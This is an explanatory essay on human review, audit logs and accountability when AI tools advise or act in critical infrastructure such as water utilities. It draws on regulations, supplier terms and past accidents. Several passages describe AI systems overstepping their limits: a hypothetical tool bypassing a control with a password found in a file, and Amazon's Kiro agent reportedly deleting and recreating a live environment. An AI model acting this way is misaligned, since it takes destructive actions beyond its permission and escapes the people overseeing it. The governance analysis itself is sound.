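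The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", since they can be unreliable and invent plausible facts. Even a language model that only words a request for the operator can distort the decision by leaving out a warning about old or hand-typed data. Ordinary software should therefore copy the readings and their warnings straight from the plant database, and the language model should write at most the summary beside them.

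Third, the AI system should have an identity in the logs distinct from normal user and machine accounts. If it works through an operator's login, its actions appear in the log as the operator's.

Other guidance covers records in less detail. NERC holds that the operator has the final say over AI advice, which fits its definition of an Operating Instruction. Sheh and Stanley describe plans for a NIST profile, a guide that would apply the agency's general AI risk framework to infrastructure. It might cover systems such as diagnostic assistants with "traceable, auditable rationales for recommendations". NIST's *Concept Note* page invites infrastructure companies to join a group that will comment on the profile, where a utility could ask for a definition of a qualified reviewer. Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents, also voluntary, recommends that organisations limit what an agent can do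 and require a person's approval at checkpoints, for example before an irreversible action.

### Supplier terms

A company that builds its tool on a commercial AI model must also follow the supplier's terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Critical infrastructure is one of the listed sensitive areas, and high-stakes actions include those that materially affect a person's safety or access to essential services.

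OpenAI's *Usage policies* now refer to high-stakes "actions", where the 2025 version used "decisions". The new word suits AI agents better, because an agent that closes a valve as step seven of a routine job may never produce anything its owner would call a decision. OpenAI's rules for its ChatGPT agent are looser. They prohibit automated decisions in managing critical infrastructure "without human involvement", and someone who typed the original request was arguably involved, even if they never saw the result.

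OpenAI's policy does not make clear whether review in advance is enough. If a pump controller ran on an OpenAI model and engineers had approved its limits months earlier, the operator could argue that a human had reviewed its actions. OpenAI could reply that nobody had reviewed any particular action. OpenAI grants some exceptions case by case, so the operator should ask before relying on this argument. A customer that breaks the policy can lose access to the models, and this could happen during a storm, when the control room needs them.

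Other suppliers have listed different uses. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review certain consumer-facing advice in fields such as law, health care and insurance. Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 required human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in similar fields. Neither list named power or water. Terms change often, so a utility should check them when it signs the contract and whenever the supplier revises them.

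### Who counts as a reviewer

| Text | Force | Who must review |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; infrastructure duties from December 2027 | People with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| New York order | Law; in force | No one, on its reported terms |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC | Voluntary | Operators and engineers |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Contract | A human |

The AI Act comes closest to describing an authorised reviewer, but it does not define "authority". The term could mean authority over the AI system, such as permission to switch it off, or authority over the equipment, such as a pump. A data scientist might have the first and an operator the second.

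The Act is much more exact about remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in a public place. Article 14 generally requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and Article 12 requires the log to identify them. The Act has no equivalent requirements for an AI recommendation to cut off a district's water.

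OpenAI's wording would allow anyone at the customer's company to review a high-stakes action, including a trainee or a manager whose budget would benefit from it. OpenAI also bars customers from implying that the AI itself holds professional credentials or authorization, so a screen that reads "Authorised by pump assistant" would be a mistake.

Despite these gaps, a company can still name its reviewers under sector licensing rules and its own authority table. But a utility that followed only the AI rules could keep complete logs and still be unable to show that the right person had approved a recommendation.

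### What the record should contain

The audit trail in the joint principles consists of the AI system's operating data, including times, inputs and outputs. Article 12 also concerns events in the AI system. A log could meet both descriptions without recording any human decisions. To show authorised review, the record has to link the system's data to the reviewer's decisions.

The following entry is for the hilltop pump. At 17:20, the utility's AI tool recommended starting pump 2 before the tank's water level fell into the fire reserve.

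| Field | Entry for 14 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advice | Start pump 2 now; leave pump 1 running. Class: operator approves |
| Inputs | Tank at 52% (17:18); demand forecast from 16:00; pump 2 "available" (typed in at 07:00) |
| Software | Account "ai-pump-advice"; model version 4.2; hard limits version 11 |
| Reviewer | R. Lind, operator on shift, personal login |
| Authority | Authority table version 7, row 1; certificate valid to June 2027; on the roster from 14:00 to 22:00 |
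| What the screen displayed | Saved copy of the request, with both alternatives, the 18:00 expiry and the warning about hand-typed data |
| Independent check | Second gauge at 51% (17:24); crew confirmed by telephone that pump 2 was ready (17:27) |
| Decision | Approved one start between 17:30 and 17:45, if the tank is below 60% and pump 1 is running |
| Reason | "Reserve could be reached by 18:20. Crew says pump 2 is fine." |
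| Times | Issued 17:20; acknowledged 17:22; approved 17:29; command sent 17:31 |
| Result | Flow confirmed at 17:32; tank stopped falling at 49% (17:36); 51% at 18:36, against 52% predicted |

The operator types only the independent check and the reason, and software can fill in the rest. If the typing takes 20 seconds per request and the control room handles 30 requests a day, it adds up to ten minutes a day. That is a modest amount of time, but it would grow if many more compulsory fields were added.

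The authority field has to record the rules as they stood at 17:29. Two years later, R. Lind may have left and the utility may be on version 12 of the table. An auditor who checked only the current roster could wrongly conclude that the operator had no right to approve the start, or miss that the certificate had lapsed at the time.

Saving what the screen displayed is just as important, because the inputs show only what the tool received. If the tool received the warning about pump 2 but a display fault hid it from the operator, the inputs alone would make it look as if the operator had ignored it.

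The utility must also save the advice rather than rely on regenerating it later. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce a different answer. The supplier may have retired the model by then. The utility should also save any explanation the tool gave, as evidence of what the operator read.

Every recommendation needs a log entry, even if no action followed. Refusals, expired requests and advice to leave a pump alone are all decisions that someone may later question. For log-only actions, the entry can cite the approved limits instead of a reviewer. If an action ran before anyone could approve it, the entry must include the version of those limits, the name of the person who approved them and the result of the later review.

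The field for reasons is the part of the log most likely to become useless. If managers use the log mainly to find someone to blame, operators will write "per procedure" every time. Choosing from a list of standard reasons produces equally uninformative entries. A short sentence in the operator's own words is better. The company might not require one for routine approvals, only when the operator refuses the advice, changes it or acts on old data.

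### Keeping the record reliable

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping records is too short for many infrastructure decisions. A utility that deleted its records after six months would lose those from an August heatwave by February, before the next summer could strain the same equipment again. Keeping records for longer takes little storage. If the tool makes 200 recommendations a day and each entry takes half a megabyte, a year's records come to about 37 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The utility could sensibly keep them for at least five years, the longest NERC allows between evaluations of a remedial action scheme, or longer if other law requires it.

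People must also be able to trust that nobody has changed the entries. One common method gives each entry a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents and from the fingerprint before it:

$$h_n = H(r_n, h_{n-1}),$$

where $r_n$ is entry number $n$, $h_{n-1}$ the previous fingerprint and $H$ a function for which finding two inputs with the same result is impractical. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so once a day the utility should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor. This protects entries only after the software has written them. It does nothing about a false reading or an action that the software never recorded.

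All the devices should take their time from one source, and the log should note when a device loses contact with that source. If the pump's controller is three minutes slow, the log will record a 17:31 start as 17:28, before the approval at 17:29, and a properly approved action will look unauthorised.

The log is also valuable to an attacker because it describes how the plant responds under stress, which readings staff distrust and who is on shift. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise protecting operating data of this kind, so the supplier should not receive the full log by default, and nobody who can change the AI tool should be able to edit its history.

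### Rebuilding ten decisions

A utility can test its records by asking an auditor to reconstruct ten past decisions from the logs alone. The auditor should know the plant but should not have worked those shifts or have any responsibility for the AI tool. An engineer from a neighbouring utility would be suitable.

1. The auditor draws five cases at random from the recommendation log, and makes sure that they include a refusal or an expired request.
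2. The auditor draws the other five from the equipment's own history, such as pump starts and dose changes, and works backwards to whoever or whatever ordered them.
3. For each case, the auditor writes a one-page account. It covers what the tool recommended and from what data, what the reviewer saw, who decided and with what authority, why, what moved, and whether the result matched the prediction.
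4. The auditor may not telephone anyone. If a question has no answer in the logs, the page says so.
5. The auditor then goes through each page with the people involved and notes where their accounts differ.

A company would be most tempted to skip the second step. Checking only the recommendation log can show that its entries are complete, but it can't reveal an action that has no entry. Suppose pump 4 started at 02:10 on a Sunday and the equipment history gives the source as "control system". That could mean the old level controller, an operator or the AI tool. Even if the start was harmless, the utility can't distinguish its AI tool's actions from those of other sources.

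In the fifth step, a difference between an operator's memory and the log doesn't prove that the log is wrong. Some of the pilots in the automation-bias studies remembered warnings that had never appeared. If an operator remembers calling the crew but the log doesn't show the call, the auditor can check the telephone records, and the utility can add those records to the log in future.

Ten records are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a share $q$ of all records is defective, the chance that a random sample of ten includes at least one defective record is $1-(1-q)^{10}$.

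| Share of records with a fault | Chance that ten random records reveal it |
|---|---|
| 30% | 97% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 1% | 10% |

Even if all ten sampled records are sound, up to about 26% of all the records could still be defective, at 95% confidence. Twelve monthly audits with no faults found would lower that limit to about 2.5%. These figures are approximate because the sample is drawn from two lists, and they depend on the auditor recognising every fault in the sample.

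The utility should decide before the audit what counts as a failure. A missing reason for a routine pump start calls for a reminder or perhaps a better form. If the auditor can't establish who approved an action that could have injured someone, or whether that person was authorised to approve it, the utility should stop acting on the tool's advice for that kind of action until it has fixed the record. The audit doesn't test whether operators paid attention. An operator who approved a bad recommendation in three seconds can still leave a complete entry, and detecting this requires planted errors or a closer look at the approval times.

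## Who answers when no one signed off

A complete log can show that nobody with the authority to approve an action did so, but not who has to answer for the result, because several parties may ask and they want different things.

The regulator checks whether the infrastructure company followed the rules, and can penalise it even if nobody suffered harm. Injured parties want compensation. Within the company, managers and operators answer to their employer, which can retrain them, discipline them or withdraw their authority. Moral accountability is about who deserves blame or owes an explanation, regardless of legal liability. Criminal cases come closest to the moral question, because prosecutors usually have to prove that the accused was at fault.

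### One bad night, five explanations

Suppose the invented water utility's AI tool recommends closing a valve at three in the morning. The valve closes, a district loses pressure, and firefighters can't save a burning house because the hydrants are nearly dry. The table shows who should normally answer for the loss, depending on why the closure lacked proper approval.

| What went wrong | To the regulator | To injured parties | Within the company | Morally |
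|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer assigned | The company | The company | The executive who put the tool into service | Anyone who knew of the gap and could have closed it |
| Reviewer unreachable | The company | The company | Whoever set the roster and the default action | The same people, unless the reviewer ignored the call |
| Wrong person approved | The company | The company, and perhaps that person's own employer | Whoever gave that person the access | The approver too, if they knew they had no authority |
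| Right person approved blindly | The company, and perhaps a licensed reviewer | The company | The reviewer, if a real check was possible; otherwise whoever set the workload | The same split |
| AI exceeded its permission | The company | The company, and the supplier if the product was defective | Whoever set and tested the software's access | Anyone who knew that the limit existed only on paper |

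The company answers to the regulator and to injured parties in every case. It has the duty to supply water and can't pass that duty to an employee, a supplier or a piece of software. Courts also generally make employers pay for their employees' negligence at work. Which individual failed is therefore mostly an internal and moral question.

When a recommendation has no assigned reviewer, the night shift is rarely at fault. For example, a routine update might have added valve closures to the tool's recommendations without anyone adding them to the authority table. The executive responsible for the tool should have had someone check for this.

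If the superintendent was out of phone range and had no deputy, the roster failed. The default action deserves at least as much attention, because an engineer decided months earlier that the valve should close if nobody answered.

A supplier's technician who lacks authority to approve an AI recommendation might do so by confirming a prompt during maintenance, believing it to be part of the job. The utility should ask who gave the technician an account with approval rights.

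Blind approval is the hardest case to judge. A superintendent who approved in four seconds, despite having ten minutes, good data and no other work, failed personally. But if the request was the thirtieth that hour, the company created the conditions for the failure. In experiments, even careful reviewers miss many errors, so missing one does not prove carelessness.

An AI tool can exceed its permission in two ways. It may use access that nobody meant to give it, and then whoever set the permissions has to explain why it had that access. Or it may bypass a working control, for example with a password it found in a file. The supplier may then also have to answer for it, especially if the supplier knew that the model behaved this way.

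### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that sometimes no one is responsible. The best-known argument, from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose to act differently. An ordinary machine has a manual that describes what it will do. Someone who uses the machine as described has control and accepts responsibility. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

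A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules while in use, so neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias gives the example of an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so they miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had adjusted itself to the building's traffic, and no one had enough control to deserve the blame.

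Matthias rejects adding a human checker as a solution. In a footnote about automated cancer diagnosis, he argues that nobody would need the machines if an expert could supervise every machine. This argument applies poorly to control rooms, where TenneT's switching tool is useful because an operator chooses among its plans. It applies much better to the pump controller that must act within a minute.

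The usual reply is that running a system without review is itself a decision. Anyone could have predicted that the tool would sometimes be wrong, even though nobody at the utility could have predicted that it would close that valve on that night. Whoever let it act unchecked took that risk on other people's behalf. Matthias similarly concedes that manufacturers might be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warnings.

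This reply covers most of the five cases above, since none of them depends on the software having learned anything, but it has two weaknesses. Taking a reasonable risk is not wrong just because it ends badly. If engineers tested the limits, an authorised person approved them and a freak event still caused harm, there may be nobody to blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) discuss a defence of this outcome by the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compare it with a bridge that collapses despite all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable precautions are for a bridge, while people disagree about what they are for AI.

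The other weakness is that nobody may have made the decision. The purchasing department bought the tool as an adviser, the IT department connected it to the control system, the supplier added a feature, and the night shift got used to letting it run. Each step looked harmless to whoever took it. Large organisations had this "problem of many hands" long before AI.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore divide the responsibility gap into four problems, which can occur separately:

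- A culpability gap means that nobody can fairly take the blame.
- A moral accountability gap means that people can't explain their own actions to each other. An operator might be unable to say why the valve had to close.
- A public accountability gap means that citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private supplier keeps its software secret.
- An active responsibility gap means that people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm beforehand, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

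This division shows why no single remedy is enough. A more explainable model would help the operator, but it wouldn't correct an engineer who thinks that safety is another department's job. Victims can receive compensation without anyone learning what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing for "meaningful human control" as a general solution, but they only sketch it. The active responsibility gap is the most useful of the four for an infrastructure company to focus on, because the company can close it before anyone gets hurt.

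### The nearest human takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different failure, in which blame falls on someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and the instrument the operators relied on gave a misleading reading. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident, but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers mostly reported human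 error, meaning the operators' errors.

Certification rules can put the human operator at fault by default. Under the rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can be at fault. A utility does much the same when it classes a tool as "advisory" and then assumes that any bad action is the approver's mistake.

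Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the press reported the accidents. So the effect is probably strongest in the first days after a public accident, when an operator can be named but no engineering analysis is available. A company should avoid announcing "operator error" in that period.

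The argument is about public perception, mainly in America, and courts can reach other conclusions. Another of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Accident investigators concentrated on the crew's actions. In May 2026, a French appeals court convicted both Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The ruling moved part of the blame from the dead pilots to the companies, 17 years after the crash. Prosecutors had pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, equal to a few minutes of its revenue, and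 both are appealing.

### The driver of the Uber test car

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because a phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

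The investigators also criticised Uber's test division for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. They criticised Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight. Fortune (2019) reported that the car's automatic emergency braking had been turned off to reduce erratic behaviour, and that Uber relied on the driver to intervene.

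Only the driver was held criminally liable. In a March 2019 letter, county attorney Polk (2019) announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Her office had taken the case because the local prosecutor had previously worked with the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

This looks like a moral crumple zone, though the driver really was at fault. She was looking at a phone when her whole job was to watch the road. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, and had removed a safeguard that might have compensated. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, but the criminal punishment fell on the driver.

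### Managers, manufacturers and a state after Überlingen

Courts took almost the opposite approach to the Überlingen collision, in which a controller working alone gave one aircraft an order that conflicted with its collision-avoidance system, TCAS. In 2004 a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed the controller, who therefore never stood trial. Prosecutors charged eight other employees of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company.

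According to SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022), a court near Zurich convicted three managers and the leader of the maintenance project in September 2007. The managers received suspended one-year prison sentences and the project leader a suspended fine. The court acquitted the other four, including the controller who had been resting, partly because controllers commonly worked alone when traffic was light. The managers could not use that excuse, because they had tolerated the practice. Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* reported that they also knew the maintenance would make the controller's work harder.

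Some of the defendants blamed the dead controller. The judge replied that none of the accused could excuse themselves by arguing that someone else might have prevented the disaster, according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*. The same reasoning would apply to a manager who left a control room with no deputy approver and later argued that the operator could have refused.

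Skyguide's chief executive avoided charges on the grounds that he was unaware of the conditions in the control centre and had no direct responsibility for them. That may be fair to an individual, but it rewards senior managers for not asking about such conditions. Managers who are charged may also be acquitted. Swissinfo's *Managers acquitted in Crossair trial* reported that another Swiss court acquitted six former managers of the airline Crossair over a crash that killed 24 people.

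Families of the Überlingen victims sued two American companies that made TCAS in civil court. According to Starrantino and Finocchiaro's *The Überlingen Case* (2012), a Barcelona court found the pilot's guide defective because it did not say clearly that TCAS took priority over a controller's orders. An appeals court then held the manufacturers fully liable. Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, narrowed this in *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015), holding them liable for the inadequate instructions but not for the design, which aviation authorities had approved and the companies could not freely change. The court also halved one company's damages because Swiss air traffic control shared the fault. An AI supplier could conclude that official approval of a product doesn't excuse a manual that fails to explain what to do when the tool and a person disagree.

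In 2006, a German court held a third party, the German state, liable for the 2002 mid-air collision because Germany had never validly transferred control of the airspace to Switzerland, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006). Skyguide had been directing traffic there for years without a proper delegation, and nobody had treated this as urgent before the fatal collision.

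### Penalties and negligence

Regulators seldom need to identify the individual at fault. Under US federal law, a company that breaks a binding grid reliability standard can be fined more than \$1.5 million per violation per day. In 2008 an engineer at Florida Power & Light disabled two layers of protection while working on a faulty switch. A short circuit then caused a large blackout. The company said the engineer had acted without authorisation, but it still agreed to a \$25 million settlement with FERC and NERC in 2009.

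Injured people in most countries can sue for negligence. They have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their loss. An American judgment from 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, happens to concern a missing attendant. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

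$$B < P \cdot L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of an accident without it and $L$ the resulting loss.

The test of whether review pays for itself has the same form. In the water main example, review cost \$4,130 and avoided an average loss of \$24,000. A utility that skipped it would look negligent, particularly if its own files contained the calculation. A court would also count the whole \$2 million loss, including the part that falls on customers. Judges treat the formula as a guide and also look at industry practice and the company's own rules. If a utility wrote an authority table and then ignored it, the table would be strong evidence against the utility.

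The family whose house burned down might still get no compensation. In 1928 New York's highest court ruled that a water company owed nothing to the owner of a warehouse that burned because the hydrants lacked pressure. Courts in some other states have decided such cases differently. Many American electricity companies also limit their liability for outages to gross negligence in their terms of service. Where such rules apply, the regulator may be the only body that can hold the company accountable.

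### Directors and software makers in Europe

The EU's NIS2 directive places cybersecurity duties on the management bodies of most medium and large companies in energy, transport and water. These bodies must approve the company's cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold managers liable for breaches. For the most important companies, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a utility with a turnover of €800 million, that is €16 million. As a last resort, authorities can seek to have a chief executive temporarily banned from managerial work.

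NIS2 concerns the security of networks and information systems, so it fits some of the five cases better than others. It covers failures of access control, such as an AI account that can reach valves it was never meant to control. An operator who carelessly approves bad advice on a secure system probably falls outside it.

Claims against software makers become easier on 9 December 2026, when the new Product Liability Directive starts to apply. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and an injured person has to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Products on the market before that date stay under the 1985 rules.

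Under the directive, a supplier can't reduce what it owes a victim by showing that a third party, such as an operator who approved the action, also made a mistake, though it may later claim a share from the operator's employer. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer, so a utility should take legal advice before it retrains a model itself. The directive compensates only individuals, for injury and for damage to private property or data, so it doesn't cover the cost of a utility's burst main or a bakery's lost day of trade.

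For these losses, and for claims against a company that used AI carelessly, people have to rely on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped them by requiring courts, in some cases, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claimant may therefore have to prove that a proper review would have stopped the action, which is difficult when reviewers often miss errors.

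### How contracts move the loss

How much of a loss the utility can recover from its supplier depends on their contract. Standard terms usually favour the supplier, often capping its liability at about a year's fees and excluding indirect losses. If a tool costs \$60,000 a year and its advice leads to a \$2 million loss, the utility would recover at most 3% under such a cap.

The supplier may also argue that the customer broke the contract. For example, a utility that ignored OpenAI's rule on human review could lose its claim as well as its access to the model.

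Such terms bind the two companies but not the injured public. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a supplier can't use a contract to exclude or limit what it owes a victim. A cap between the companies can be reasonable, because a small software firm couldn't insure every city that uses its product. It becomes a problem when the utility bears all of a risk that the supplier controls, such as an overnight update that changes the tool's behaviour without notice.

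### Amazon's outages and "user error"

Two disputes involving different parts of Amazon show how hard it can be to agree on what AI contributed to a failure.

The earlier incident involved Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption in mid-December 2025 lasted 13 hours, according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. The newspaper also reported a second AWS outage involving AI tools.

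Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool could have produced the same result. It said the event affected only one service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) also reports Amazon's explanation that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but had broader permissions than the engineers expected.

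If Amazon is right, the agent had technical permission for what it did, but people hadn't meant to allow it. "User error" is then accurate but incomplete, because the user could be the engineer who ran the agent, the person who configured the role, or the team that allowed changes to a live system without a second approval. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems, which suggests the error was the team's.

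The later dispute was about Amazon's shopping website, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. In one of them, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the reporting. According to the Financial Times, an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting that would discuss it. CNBC obtained documents in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

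The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this, as Rogelberg (2026) noted in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Several later articles still present the rule as fact, including The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Anyone who cites Amazon as a precedent for senior sign-off is relying on a disputed report. The peer review rule introduced after the cloud incident is safer to cite, because Amazon confirmed it.

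Amazon said that only one of the retail incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as unrelated to AI, saying its systems had let an engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

That last claim is hard to accept in full. The weak safeguards may explain why the outage was so large, but according to Amazon the bad advice came first. For a control room, this is the more instructive of the two incidents. The engineer was presumably authorised to make the change, and an approval log would have looked normal. The engineer who trusted the advice could share responsibility with whoever left the old page in the wiki and whoever built a tool that did not display the page's age.

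Amazon makes and sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the user, while the newspaper's sources may have had their own reasons to blame the tool. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the access records. A utility in the same position would have to give its regulator such records and a fuller explanation than "user error".

### Assigning responsibility in advance

The utility can answer most of these questions before it switches on an AI tool. For each tool, it first names one executive, who signs a short statement of what the tool may do, which actions it may take without case-by-case approval and why, and when the permission expires. If the statement lapses, the tool goes back to only giving advice.

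British banking has used a similar system since 2016. Senior managers have written responsibilities, and regulators can fine them personally for failing to take reasonable steps. After the bank TSB botched a move to a new computer system in 2018, regulators fined it £48.65 million. One of them later fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not properly supervising the outsourcing. A manager with a written duty to supervise can't easily plead ignorance, the excuse that protected the head of Skyguide.

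A named executive without real power would just take the blame for failures they could not prevent. The executive needs the authority to switch the tool off, a budget for deputies and testing, and regular reports on expired requests and missed errors. The savings from the tool should not determine the executive's bonus.

Below the executive, written delegation assigns each remaining question to one role.

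| Question | Who answers | What they sign |
|---|---|---|
| Should this tool run, and may it ever act first? | Named executive | The statement and its expiry date |
| Does every hour have an approver and a deputy? | Control-room manager | The roster |
| Can the software reach only what it should? | Control engineer | A test of the gateway and accounts |
| Should this action happen now? | Authorised reviewer | The approval or refusal |
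| What does the tool leave out or do badly? | Supplier | A list of known limits, attached to the contract |

Each person should accept the delegation in writing and know who takes over when they are on leave. People who delegate a task still have to check that somebody is doing it. If two roles seem to share a question, the executive decides which one answers, because shared responsibility is how the many-hands problem starts.

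The contract should match the table. The supplier agrees to announce every model change in advance and to install none without the utility's approval. After an incident, it provides its logs and keeps the model version available for investigators. The utility can accept a cap on liability for ordinary losses and ask for a much higher one where the supplier alone controls the risk, such as an unannounced update or a defect it concealed. The utility should refuse any clause under which an operator's approval releases the supplier from all liability.

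Staff also need protection when they refuse or delay. If refusing good advice brings as much blame as accepting bad advice, an operator who wants only to avoid blame does better to accept advice that has a 45% chance of being wrong. If refusing good advice brings only a tenth as much blame, the same operator does better to refuse any advice with more than about a 9% chance of being wrong.

It should still be possible to blame an operator for refusing advice, because one who rejected everything would leave tanks empty. The "just culture" rules in European aviation law offer a workable standard. Front-line staff are not punished for decisions that fit their experience and training, but gross negligence and deliberate violations remain punishable. A utility can adopt the same rule and state that it covers an honest refusal, a request for more time and a decision to switch the tool off, even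 if the advice later proves right.

Operators will judge the policy by what happens to the first colleague who uses it. Once a year, someone outside the operations department should therefore compare the pay, shifts and promotions of operators who often refuse the AI's advice with those of operators who rarely do. A comparison of eight operators will prove little, so the reviewer should also ask each of them privately whether they would wake the superintendent at three in the morning over a doubt they couldn't quite explain.
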